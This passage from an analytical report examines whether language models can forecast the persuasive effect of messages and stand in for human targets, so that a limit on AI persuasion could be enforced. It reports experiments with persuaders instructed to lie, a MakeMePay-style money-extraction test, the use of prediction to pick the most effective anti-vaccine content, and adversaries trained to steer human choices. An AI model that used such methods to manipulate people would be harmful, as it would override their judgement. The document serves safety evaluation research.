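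The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' 2024 working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. That figure doesn't describe the published results because it comes from an earlier version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

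GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of these experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online by the model's training cutoff, and the correlation remained high, which makes memory an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's success. Predictions from prominent open-weight models also correlated strongly with the real effects. These results are much better evidence than the job-applicant experiment that Saxena and colleagues used, because the models' training text may have included that experiment's results. But the unpublished studies were the same kind of survey experiment as the published ones, so they don't show how well GPT-4 would predict the effects of a different kind of influence.

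The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome. Kolluri and colleagues mention one that compared 25 ways to reduce hostility between supporters of different parties. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4 on the megastudies, so these effects seem to be hard for anyone to predict. taz describes the megastudies as field experiments, and real behaviour may be harder to predict than survey answers.

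Another possible reason is that interventions with the same goal tend to have similar effects. Suppose each forecast is the true effect plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 pp. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 6 pp, the correlation between forecasts and effects is 6/√(6² + 3²) ≈ 0.89. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 pp, the correlation falls to 2/√(2² + 3²) ≈ 0.55, although the forecasts are just as accurate in percentage points.

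Effects in an archive of unrelated experiments probably vary widely, since some studies change the facts of a story and others change only a few words. An AI system that drafts 12 replies to one user on one question chooses among much more similar options. The megastudies are therefore probably a better guide to how well a predictor could rank those replies.

### Ranking effects and estimating their size

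GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Human forecasters overestimated them too, as taz notes. A high correlation is compatible with this error, because correlation measures only how closely the forecasts and the true effects follow a rising straight line. If f is the forecast, τ the true effect, a any number and b any positive number, then

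corr(a + b·f, τ) = corr(f, τ).

So doubling every forecast, or adding 10 pp to each, leaves the correlation unchanged. The invented example below applies this to a specification that allows an average shift of at most 5 pp. All figures except the correlations are in percentage points.

| Message | True effect | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fairness | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
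| Personal story | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert opinion | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| List of facts | 6 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation with true effect | | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

A and B rank the messages perfectly. A doubles every effect, as GPT-4 did on average, so a screen that uses it blocks the expert opinion unnecessarily. B halves every effect, so the screen lets through the list of facts, whose actual effect exceeds the limit. C puts two messages in the wrong order and has the lowest correlation, but only C leads to the right decision on all four messages.

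Someone who wants to persuade as many people as possible needs only the ranking, since the top message is the same whether its effect is 3 or 12 percentage points. Bickley describes how Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this kind of misuse by examining whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. A model that refuses to write such content might still help someone choose the most effective item from an existing set. Current predictors may therefore be more useful for increasing persuasion than for enforcing a limit on it.

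An operator who knows that a predictor's forecasts are twice the true effects can halve them, but the forecasts for individual messages will still contain errors. After the best straight-line correction, the typical error is s·√(1 − r²), where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and r is the correlation between forecasts and true effects. With s = 4 pp and r = 0.8, that is 2.4 pp. If the errors are normally distributed, a message's true effect has at least a 95 percent chance of being under 5 pp only if its corrected forecast is below about 1 pp. A screen that requires this level of confidence would have to block many harmless messages, even though most social scientists would consider a correlation of 0.8 excellent.

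The correction also depends on the model, so an operator who switched models would have to estimate it again. *LLMs in the Lab*, a preprint, compared simulated data from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with real results from a mathematics task and a social judgment task. It reports that all three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size and Perplexity came closest to the human data.

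How well models rank effects can also change abruptly from one model to the next. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had two models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was a single experiment, so the exact figures may not be typical.

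Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI replace human subjects?*, show most clearly the gap between predicting an effect's direction and predicting its size. They reran 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the 618 main effects, but only 19 percent of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were larger than the original studies' confidence intervals allowed. GPT-4 also produced a significant effect in 72 percent of the cases where the original study had found none.

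Some of that excess may come from simulated participants being too similar. Psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers, so if a model's answers vary half as much as people's, the standardized effect doubles even when the model predicts the averages perfectly. The same lack of variety makes small differences look statistically significant. In a Stanford feature (2025), the researcher Anthis lists the known faults of simulated subjects as insufficient variety, bias, flattery and poor generalization to new settings. A limit set in percentage points depends only on the averages, so the overestimate relevant to such a limit could be smaller than these results suggest.

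Cui and colleagues also tested 138 interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a message persuades parents but not other adults. GPT-4 reproduced only 47 percent of these interactions. Some of the original findings may have been false, because interactions are harder to measure than main effects. But a weakness in predicting interactions would be serious for a predictor of personalized messages, because personalization works only if different people respond differently to the same argument. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups, though Bickley notes some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples.

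### Socrates on new studies and new conditions

Fine-tuning on past experiments might correct the predicted effect sizes. Kolluri and colleagues trained Socrates on 170 survey experiments from SocSci210 and tested it on the other 40. They scored it by the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers, which is roughly how far the predicted answers would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. With every answer scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.15 means 15 percent of the scale.

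On the unseen studies, fine-tuning reduced the distance for the larger of the two Socrates models by 26 percent, from 0.205 to 0.151. That percentage comes from the latest version of the paper, while the abstract that Kolluri and colleagues published for the 2025 EMNLP conference gives 36 percent. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 0.174, and a rule that spreads its answers evenly over the scale scored 0.203. The 26 percent improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the Socrates model was no better than this rule before fine-tuning.

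The gains were much larger when Socrates had been trained on part of the study. Kolluri and colleagues tested this on studies with at least four conditions or outcomes, holding out a quarter of the conditions or a quarter of the outcome questions. The table shows the best result of ordinary fine-tuning for the smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which was evaluated on all three tests.

| What was new | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Even spread | New sample of people |
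|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| The outcome question | 0.224 | 0.114 | 49% | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| The condition | 0.219 | 0.063 | 71% | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last column gives an estimate of how far a new sample of people would differ from the original one by chance alone. On new conditions, the model's predictions were closer to the original sample than that, which can happen because a new sample adds its own random noise.

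Kolluri and colleagues suggest that language models can predict how a change in the text shifts people's answers, but predict the baseline answers inaccurately. Data from other conditions of the same study supply that baseline. If this is right, a developer could measure people's opinions on a question after showing them a few messages, and then predict the effects of many others.

A less encouraging explanation, that the model learned nothing about persuasion, fits the results equally well. Most messages in survey experiments move people only slightly, so the answers to a question look similar in every condition. A model that copied the answers from the conditions it had seen would predict that the new message has no effect. If the message moved everyone by 3 pp, the copied distribution would still get an excellent score, because it would be only about 0.03 away from the real one, apart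 from sampling noise. Separating the two explanations would require measuring errors in the predicted differences between conditions, which the distance score doesn't do.

On entirely new studies, the score still limits the error in the forecast of a group's average answer. The average can't be further off than the distribution as a whole, so the forecast is wrong by at most 15 pp in a typical condition, three times the 5 pp limit. Errors that are the same for the treated and control groups cancel out in the predicted effect, but the score doesn't guarantee that they will be the same.

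Training on more participants from the same studies would probably not help much. When Kolluri and colleagues varied the share of participants they trained on, accuracy levelled off once they used around 10 percent of them. They think larger models could make better use of the rest. A model may also learn most of what it can about one study from a few hundred people, and need a greater variety of messages to learn more.

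### The conclusions of field experiments

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they find work or enrol in a health plan. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT models on 276 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extracted the design and conclusions of each experiment. A manual check then removed 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or didn't appear in the original paper, which left 1,261.

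For each conclusion, Claude wrote two false alternatives. If the real finding was that housing vouchers reduce employment, one alternative was that they increase it and the other was that the two are unrelated. A GPT model read the design of the experiment and picked one of the three statements, and Chen and colleagues repeated this 20 times for each conclusion. GPT-4o had the best result, with 78 percent correct when it first listed the factors that should decide the answer and 75 percent when it did not.

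Random guessing would score 33 percent. A model that guessed only between the two options other than "unrelated" would probably score close to 50 percent, because published papers usually report that a treatment had some effect. GPT-4o clearly did better than both.

The score measures only whether GPT-4o predicted the direction of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". GPT-4o would get the same credit whether the true increase was 1 percent or 30. Many of the experiments also tested job training, vouchers or financial incentives rather than messages. The 78 percent score is therefore evidence that language models can often predict which way people will respond to a change in their circumstances, but it is weak evidence that they can predict how much a message will affect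 people.

GPT-4o's mistakes were also consistent. It was right nearly every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18 percent. Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer, a popular way to improve reliability, would not have corrected those errors. An operator who trusted forecasts because they were stable would have been misled on almost one conclusion in five.

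It would be useful to know in advance which conclusions belong to that 18 percent. Chen and colleagues blame complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, based on a regression of accuracy on the topic and tone of each conclusion. The evidence is weak. For GPT-4o's best set-up, topic and tone explained only 1.7 percent of the variation in accuracy, which could be due to chance (p = 0.32). The analysis also covered only 955 of the conclusions, because Claude's content filter stopped it from labelling the others, which were probably among the most sensitive.

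To check for memorization, Chen and colleagues compared accuracy by year of publication. GPT-4o did best on papers from 2024, even though its training data ended in October 2023. However, economists often circulate drafts for years before publication, so the training data may have included the results anyway. Ashokkumar and colleagues' check is stronger because it also excluded studies posted online.

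### From survey texts to AI persuasion

The survey experiments that tested numerical forecasts mostly measured what people said, and the field experiments that measured real behaviour tested only the predicted direction of effects. Neither shows that a model can predict how much a message changes behaviour. This matters because, in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI had a larger effect on donations than on political attitudes.

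The messages differ too. GPT-4's ability to rank short, fixed survey texts will probably carry over to short AI-written texts on similar topics, because the task is almost the same. There is much less reason to expect it to carry over to conversations, because their content depends on the user's replies.

An operator who uses survey data to correct a predictor's tendency to overestimate gives up any margin of safety that the tendency might provide in these unfamiliar cases. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, a static message moved people by about 7 pp and a conversation by a little over 10. Suppose a predictor forecasts 14 pp for both because it uses the topic and argument but not the format. The operator tests it on static messages, finds that its forecasts are twice the actual effects, and halves all of them. Both forecasts are now 7 pp, which is correct for the message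 but about 3 pp too low for the conversation. Before the correction, the forecast for the conversation was about 4 pp too high.

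## Simulated targets compared with real people in conversation

Forecasting the effect of a conversation requires a simulated target to supply the user's replies, which a fixed message does not need. The target is usually a chat model prompted with a description of a person. Developers already use such models to test and train sales agents and other assistants. But a simulated target can help enforce a limit only if its stated beliefs change when a real person's would.

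### Belief reports after every turn

Most persuasion experiments measure belief only before and after a conversation, so they can't show where in the conversation a simulated target departs from a real one. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a web platform where participants also report their belief after every message from the persuader. American participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5, whose instructions allowed it to lie, then argued for the side they had leaned against, usually for four turns and in messages of up to 300 characters.

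Moore and colleagues tracked how the beliefs of 84 people changed as they discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. A clustering algorithm divided them into 44 people who moved an average of 4 points towards GPT-5's side and 40 who moved an average of 44 points. The second group moved a long way in the early turns and then part of the way back. A simulated target that moved everyone by the overall average, about 23 points, would resemble few of these people. An operator who stopped the simulation after the first turn or two would probably overestimate the final effect on the second group.

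The evidence that these are two kinds of people is weaker. The algorithm had to return two clusters, even if people varied smoothly. Participants who agreed more strongly with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because they had more room to move. Someone who starts at 90 can fall 35 points further than someone who starts at 55. Moore and colleagues also did not subtract the change in a control group, so the 23 points overstate the persuasive effect if some of the change would have happened anyway. Some of it could have, because people who give an extreme first answer partly by chance tend to give a milder one later.

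### Three simulated targets

Moore and colleagues compared three simulated targets. The first was a language model that played a person with a given starting belief. The second was the same kind of model, but its prompt also listed related beliefs and the links between them. The third was a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of every combination of a few linked beliefs, so that evidence about one belief also changes the probability of the others.

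A language model proposed four related beliefs for each of 27 claims. For the claim about social media, one such belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. A second model estimated how probable each combination of true and false beliefs was. During a conversation, the simulator handles each message from the persuader in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It scores each one for its direction, its relevance to each belief, and its use of logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility.
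2. The network updates its probabilities. Each argument has a force f, which depends on its relevance and rhetoric, and a direction u between −1 and 1. If u is positive, the program multiplies the probability of every combination in which the belief is true by 1 + f·u. If u is negative, it divides by 1 + f·|u|. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

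Suppose a belief has a probability of 60 percent, and an argument for it has f = 0.5 and u = 0.8. The multiplier is 1.4, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.1 and the probability rises to 68 percent. The probability of the main claim then changes too, by an amount that depends on how closely the two are linked.

The table shows how the three targets did on four tests. All figures are on a scale of 100 points.

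| Target | Human-likeness | Movement under bare repetition minus movement under GPT-5 | Gap between arguing for and against | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | Not measured | Not measured | 15.1 |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | −6.9 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | +7.6 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Language model with related beliefs in its prompt | 64.2 | +9.8 | 23.6 | 14.5 |

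In the repetition test, the persuader wrote only that the claim was true, or that it was false, every turn. This moved both language models further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, the plain model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet ended at about 3 percent after GPT-5's arguments but, from the same starting point, at 92 percent after the repeated sentence.

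The Bayesian network moved less under repetition than under argument, which seems more sensible. But this result probably follows from its design, because the network bases an argument's force on its logic, emotion and credibility, and a bare assertion has little of these. Moore and colleagues ran this test only on simulators, so there is no figure for real people. We can tell that the language models' response is implausible, but not whether the network's response is the right size.

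The next column shows whether a target is easier to move in one direction. Moore and colleagues paired conversations about the same claim, mirroring the target's starting belief and switching the persuader's side. On the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, the language model with related beliefs in its prompt went from 1 to 93 percent when GPT-5 argued in favour. When GPT-5 argued against, the model's belief stayed at 99 percent. An operator who used this target to enforce a limit would block arguments for restoring the vote and let through arguments against it, whatever their effects on real people. Real people may also be easier to move in one direction on some issues, but these tests include no human figure for comparison.

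The choice of target also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues paired each target with six persuaders (five frontier models and the repeated sentence) and ran 405 conversations per pair. Repetition came second against the plain language model, first against the language model with related beliefs, and last against the Bayesian network. A target on which one repeated sentence beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is a poor guide to choosing between persuaders, and would be even less suitable for training one.

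### Human-likeness and accuracy

The Bayesian network scored slightly higher than real people on human-likeness, so at the top of the range the score can't be measuring resemblance to real people. GPT-5.4 produced the scores by reading each conversation along with the target's belief reports and rating from 0 to 100 how human the target seemed. It belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4 mini, which splits arguments and writes replies for the network. Each average covers 50 conversations, although the cohort that supplied the human ones is listed with only 32.

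The replay test is closer to what an operator needs. Moore and colleagues gave each simulated target the starting beliefs of a real participant, ran the conversation, and compared the target's final beliefs with that participant's. The error is the average of the errors in the final belief about the main claim, the final related beliefs, and how much the related beliefs changed. The network's error was 14.3 points and the plain model's was 14.5, so the network was about a quarter of a point more accurate, even though it scored nearly 17 points higher on human-likeness.

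Other participants with similar starting beliefs gave a slightly worse prediction, with an error of 15.1 points. That comparison is noisy because it divides 76 people into 16 groups, an average of fewer than five each. The replay test covers only the claim about social media. Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot and call their findings provisional, and the control group for their main persuasion results had only nine people. The most useful result may be that a target can seem far more human to a judge and still forecast real people's beliefs no better.

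Language models may also respond to the wrong features of an argument. In 32 of the PersuasionTrace conversations, people changed their views less when GPT-5 emphasized its own credibility, for example by claiming relevant experience. Moore and colleagues found the same association in 750 debates from an earlier study. These are correlations, and a persuader might cite credentials because an argument is already going badly. But *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that language models give credibility signals more weight than people do, and emotional appeals less. It compared models with people in online discussions who had stated whether a reply changed their view.

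If this holds in conversation, a forecast from a simulated target would be too high for a persuader that claims expertise and too low for one that appeals to emotion. The low forecast is the dangerous error when enforcing a limit on persuasion, because it could let through a persuader that exceeds the limit. In the same comparison, all the models were harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as an outside observer than when they played the person who had posted, so the forecast depends partly on how the operator phrases the question. All of this evidence comes from single replies, so it doesn't show whether the differences grow or shrink over several turns.

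### Payments by models and payments by people

AI developers also use simulated targets to measure whether a new model is dangerously persuasive. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to get money out of another. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, ran a version with human participants, who talked to a GPT-4o agent for six to ten turns and then decided whether to pay. The agent asked for money without naming a cause. In the control group, 32.4 percent of people agreed to pay, compared with the success rate of up to 57 percent that the paper cites for GPT-4o in OpenAI's test.

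Fan and colleagues were mainly testing whether a lesson about how language models work makes people harder to persuade, so this comparison was a side result. The 133 people in their control group were split between three scenarios, so only about 40 did this one. With 40 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around 32.4 percent runs from about 18 to 47 percent, which is still below 57. But 57 percent is the highest figure OpenAI reported, and the two tests may have differed in their prompts and conversation lengths.

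Two features of the experiment bias the human figure in opposite directions. Participants knew that nobody would take real money from them, which probably made them more willing to pay. They had also just watched a video about the history of AI, and their average trust in AI fell afterward from 4.91 to 4.54 on a 7-point scale. This may have made them warier than usual. I think the first effect is probably larger, in which case the model-to-model test overstates people's willingness to pay by more than these figures suggest. If the test were used to set a limit on influence, this error would be on the safe side.

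### Real customers and the next reply

Participants in experiments have agreed to take part and usually finish the conversation, whereas customers can leave. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult son or daughter, and 793 of them paid. Chen removed everything after the first payment because messages about the purchased service would have revealed the outcome.

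Chen compares only the next reply, so that early errors don't compound. At three points in each conversation, the simulator receives the real history and a profile of the parent, and writes the parent's next message. A language model then assigns each message, real and simulated, a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias at that point is the simulated stage minus the real one. Both messages follow the same history and the same model labels both, so neither the sales agent's behaviour nor a general tendency to mislabel that history can explain a difference between them.

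Chen applied this method to 374 conversations, about half of them with customers who bought. The table shows the percentage of replies at three of the stages, with Claude as the simulator.

| Group | Stage | Real replies | Simulated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers | Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers | Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers | Deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers | Resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
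| Buyers | Considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The average bias was 0.40 of a stage for non-buyers and 0.09 for buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly but fails to reproduce non-buyers. But the simulated buyers were also considering a purchase 13 percentage points more often than the real ones, so the small average bias for buyers must partly reflect errors that cancel out.

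Comparing buyers with non-buyers has a deeper problem. Chen sorts customers by whether they buy, which happens after the reply and isn't available to the simulator. Suppose 100 customers reach the same point with the same history, and 20 of them resist in their next message. Of those 20, 18 don't buy, and of the other 80, 42 don't buy. So 30 percent of the 60 non-buyers resisted, compared with 5 percent of the 40 buyers. A perfect simulator would resist 20 percent of the time after this history, so it would seem to resist too little for the non-buyers and too much for the buyers.

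A difference in bias between the two groups therefore doesn't prove that the simulator is faulty, although Chen's definition of a faithful simulator requires the difference to be zero. A fairer test is the bias over all customers, weighted by each group's real share, which should be close to zero for a perfect simulator. Non-buyers made up 71.6 percent of the 2,790 customers, so the overall bias was 0.716 × 0.40 + 0.284 × 0.09 ≈ 0.31 of a stage. The simulated customers showed too much interest in buying overall, and hindsight can't explain this bias.

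The same calculation also changes the meaning of Chen's test of an obvious remedy, telling the simulator that it may be uninterested, impatient or evasive. With this instruction, the bias became 0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Chen argues that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. But the overall bias fell to about 0.02 of a stage, and we would expect even a perfect simulator to be slightly too engaged for non-buyers and too resistant for buyers. The instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks, although a correct average doesn't prove that the simulated customers resisted at the right moments.

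Chen's comparison by sales tactic avoids the hindsight problem because the tactic comes before the reply. After a neutral question from the agent, 3.5 percent of real replies and 4.7 percent of simulated ones were at the considering stage. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3 and 75.2 percent. When the agent pressed the customer to buy, 18.9 percent of real customers and 10.7 percent of simulated ones resisted. A developer who tested tactics on these simulated customers would therefore overestimate the benefit of pitching relative to asking questions. Chen reports these figures only for the simulator without the extra instruction.

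Chen, the paper's only author, used language models to assign all the labels and did not check them against human judgment. "Busy" counts as resistance, but some parents may just have been busy. Results were similar when a DeepSeek model replaced Claude as either the simulator or the labeller, so they don't depend on one particular model. However, the results all come from one company, in a setting where parents may refuse indirectly to be polite. The method also needs a real reply for comparison, so it gives no information about the moment when a customer stops answering.

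### Pushback in ordinary conversations

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) applied a similar method to conversations more ordinary than sales. Huang selected 1,777 cases from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between real users and OpenAI's models, in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. A simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then decided whether each real or simulated message pushed back, for example by disputing the assistant's answer or insisting on the original position.

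| Who wrote the reply | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Huang's main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed with it. Disagreement raised the pushback rates of Sonnet and Opus about as much as it raised real users' rates, but both models pushed back far too often in either case. Haiku came closest to the real rates. The Claude figures are less certain because those models wrote replies for only 200 of the conversations, but the simulators clearly differed, even within the same family, so a developer can't infer one model's behavior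 from another's.

Luna's result also depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2 percent of Luna's replies claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request, compared with 5.7 percent for real users. Huang's main analysis doesn't count these replies as pushback. Claude read 40 of them and judged that in about half, the user was insisting in other words. Counting that share as pushback reduces the shortfall relative to real users from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8, and counting all such replies removes it.

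A second finding, which also holds under these different definitions, is that Luna's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was wrong. Luna pushed back on 21 percent of the challenges that another language model judged correct and 49 percent of those it judged incorrect, compared with 19 and 24 percent for real users. The contrast was larger for endorsements, at 16 and 58 percent for Luna and 7 and 12 percent for real users. In one case, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

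An operator who relies on simulated targets could underestimate the effect of a persuader's false claims. A simulated target like Luna would dispute many of the inaccurate claims GPT-4o made in the British political experiments, whereas most real users would let them pass. The forecast would be too low if targets that dispute a claim are also less influenced by it. That link is an inference, because Huang measured replies, not beliefs.

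Neither of Huang's two remedies solved the problem. Showing Luna what real users had written in similar situations did not clearly change how it responded to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, reduced the average effect of correctness from 41 to 31 percentage points. That instruction mainly stopped Luna from correcting its own position and had little effect on how often it disputed a mistaken challenge.

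No person checked Huang's labels against the paper's own definitions, a weakness they share with Chen's. On a separate public dataset, the model that labelled pushback found only about 45 percent of real disagreements. With one of two alternative models, Luna showed no shortfall on a sample of 100 conversations. Real assistants also don't choose at random which positions to challenge, so the positions they challenged may have differed from those they endorsed. This affects the comparison of real and simulated replies less, because both follow the same conversation histories.

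### Participants and their simulated twins

Some results are more favourable to simulation. According to Huang, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that participants and their simulated twins respond similarly to the same features of a conversation. In the experiment, 530 people in 52 countries talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. GPT-4o repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using that person's demographic details, values and stated wishes for AI. The experiment measured which version people preferred and did not test whether the conversations changed their beliefs.

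As a group, the twins ranked the models much as the people did. The correlation between the two sets of overall scores was 0.98 when the twins had their own conversations and 0.99 when they only read the human conversations. However, each correlation is based on only four models, and the twins that read the human conversations put the top two in the wrong order.

The response to particular features is better evidence. An extra 100 characters of text raised the odds that people ranked a model first by 15%, and an extra point for flattery on a 10-point scale raised them by 18%. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between people and twins in the effects of length, flattery, specific advice and firm opinions. The exception was warmth (behaving like a friend), which the twins valued less. If these similarities extended to persuasion, a simulated target could correctly predict how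 much a change in style matters even when its individual answers were wrong.

Individual predictions were often wrong. Twins that read the real conversations picked the person's favourite model 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8 percent of the time. One cause of the errors was a bias towards models listed first. When the twins had their own conversations, they ranked the first model listed as the best in 44.9 percent of cases and the last in only 7.2 percent. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the group's ranking, but it still made individual predictions worse. Such cancellation can help an operator enforce a limit on the average effect, but it doesn't help protect individual users.

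The twins' accuracy fell to 32.3 percent when they held the conversations themselves, which removed about half of their advantage over guessing. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a person who had a different conversation might also have preferred a different model. But the twins' conversations were also unlike the real ones. On scales from 1 to 10, an automated judge rated the twins 3.41 for flattering the assistant, compared with 1.18 for real users, and 2.27 for natural writing, compared with 7.28 for real users. The twins preferred general topics such as universal basic income, while some real users wanted to discuss abortion or immigration.

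The assistants behaved differently too. With simulated users, their answers scored 0.85 points higher for being specific and 1.25 points higher for being opinionated. An operator who measured a system's influence on simulated users would therefore partly be measuring a style that the system doesn't use with real users.

Kirk and colleagues also found that an extra point of flattery from the assistant predicted 0.057 points more from the user in the next turn, for both people and twins. In the other direction, an extra point from a real user predicted 0.151 points more from the assistant, but an extra point from a twin predicted 0.084 points less. Real conversations therefore tended weakly to become more flattering on both sides, while simulated ones did not. If the same is true of trust or agreement, a simulation could miss a slow build-up of influence even though the simulated user reacts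 correctly to each message.

### Agreement between experiments and field records

Most of these comparisons, in the laboratory and in the field, suggest that a chat model with a simple prompt is too cooperative when it plays a person. Huang's results look like an exception, because four of the five simulators disputed the assistant more often than real users did. But a user who disputes a fact is still taking part, and people also resist by leaving, as when a parent writes "Busy." Huang's simulators could end the conversation without replying but rarely did. Chat models may therefore argue too much and leave too rarely, and the net error in a forecast would depend on which matters more for a given persuader.

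Adjusting a simulated target's forecasts by a fixed percentage would not be enough to make them safe, because the size of the error depends on what the target is told or asked. In the sales records, simulated customers showed far too much interest after a pitch but about the right amount after a neutral question. In WildChat, Luna pushed back about as often as real users when the assistant's challenge was correct, but twice as often as they did when it was incorrect. A correction based on honest, low-pressure conversations would be wrong for a system that uses pressure or false claims.

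In the studies of field records, Chen and Huang both return the simulator to the real history before every reply, so their figures include no errors carried over from earlier simulated turns. Chen expects the gap to widen if the simulator runs on its own, but didn't test this. It could also narrow if conversations recover from mistakes. Only the experiments let simulated targets run without these resets, and PersuasionTrace was the only experiment to compare the resulting beliefs with those of real people, over four turns and on one claim.

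## Experiments that optimize against a learned model of people

A slightly inaccurate simulated target may do little harm when an operator runs only a few conversations with it. The harm can grow when a system searches for whatever moves the target most, because the search will also find the target's mistakes. Several experiments have tested this by optimizing a system against a model of people and then trying the system on real people. If the search mostly found mistakes in the model, the system should affect people much less than it affected the model.

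### Three games with an adversary

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the clearest experiments of this kind in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first fitted a small recurrent network to records of people playing a game under normal conditions. Such a network keeps a running summary of the game so far and uses it to predict the player's next move. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train another program, the adversary, to control part of the game and steer the simulated player towards a chosen behaviour. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many games. Finally, new people on Mechanical Turk played against the trained adversary.

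In one game, a person chooses 100 times between two squares and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares would pay. Its goal is to make the person favour one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It does this mainly by placing rewards on the other square when the person is unlikely to choose it, so the person never sees most of them. For example, some simulated players returned to the target right after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square for that next choice.

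The go/no-go game lasts 350 trials, and people must hold back their response when a rare symbol appears. The adversary can change only the order of the symbols, and it chooses an order to cause as many errors as possible. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes.

The last game has ten rounds. In each, an investor receives 20 units and sends some of them to a trustee, the experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns a share. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. One version of the adversary was optimized to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. Another was optimized to make both players' earnings equal.

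| Game | People whose data trained the model | New people tested | Effect on the model | Effect on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Target chosen 76.4% of the time | Target chosen 70% of the time |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | Not reported | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order |
| Trust | 232 | 209 (earnings) and 155 (equality) | Slightly better than on people | Both versions moved the outcome towards their goal |

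All three adversaries worked on people, but only the two-square game allows a numerical comparison between the model and people. Assuming an even split between the squares without steering, the adversary shifted the model's choices by 26.4 percentage points and people's by 20, so about three quarters of the effect carried over to people.

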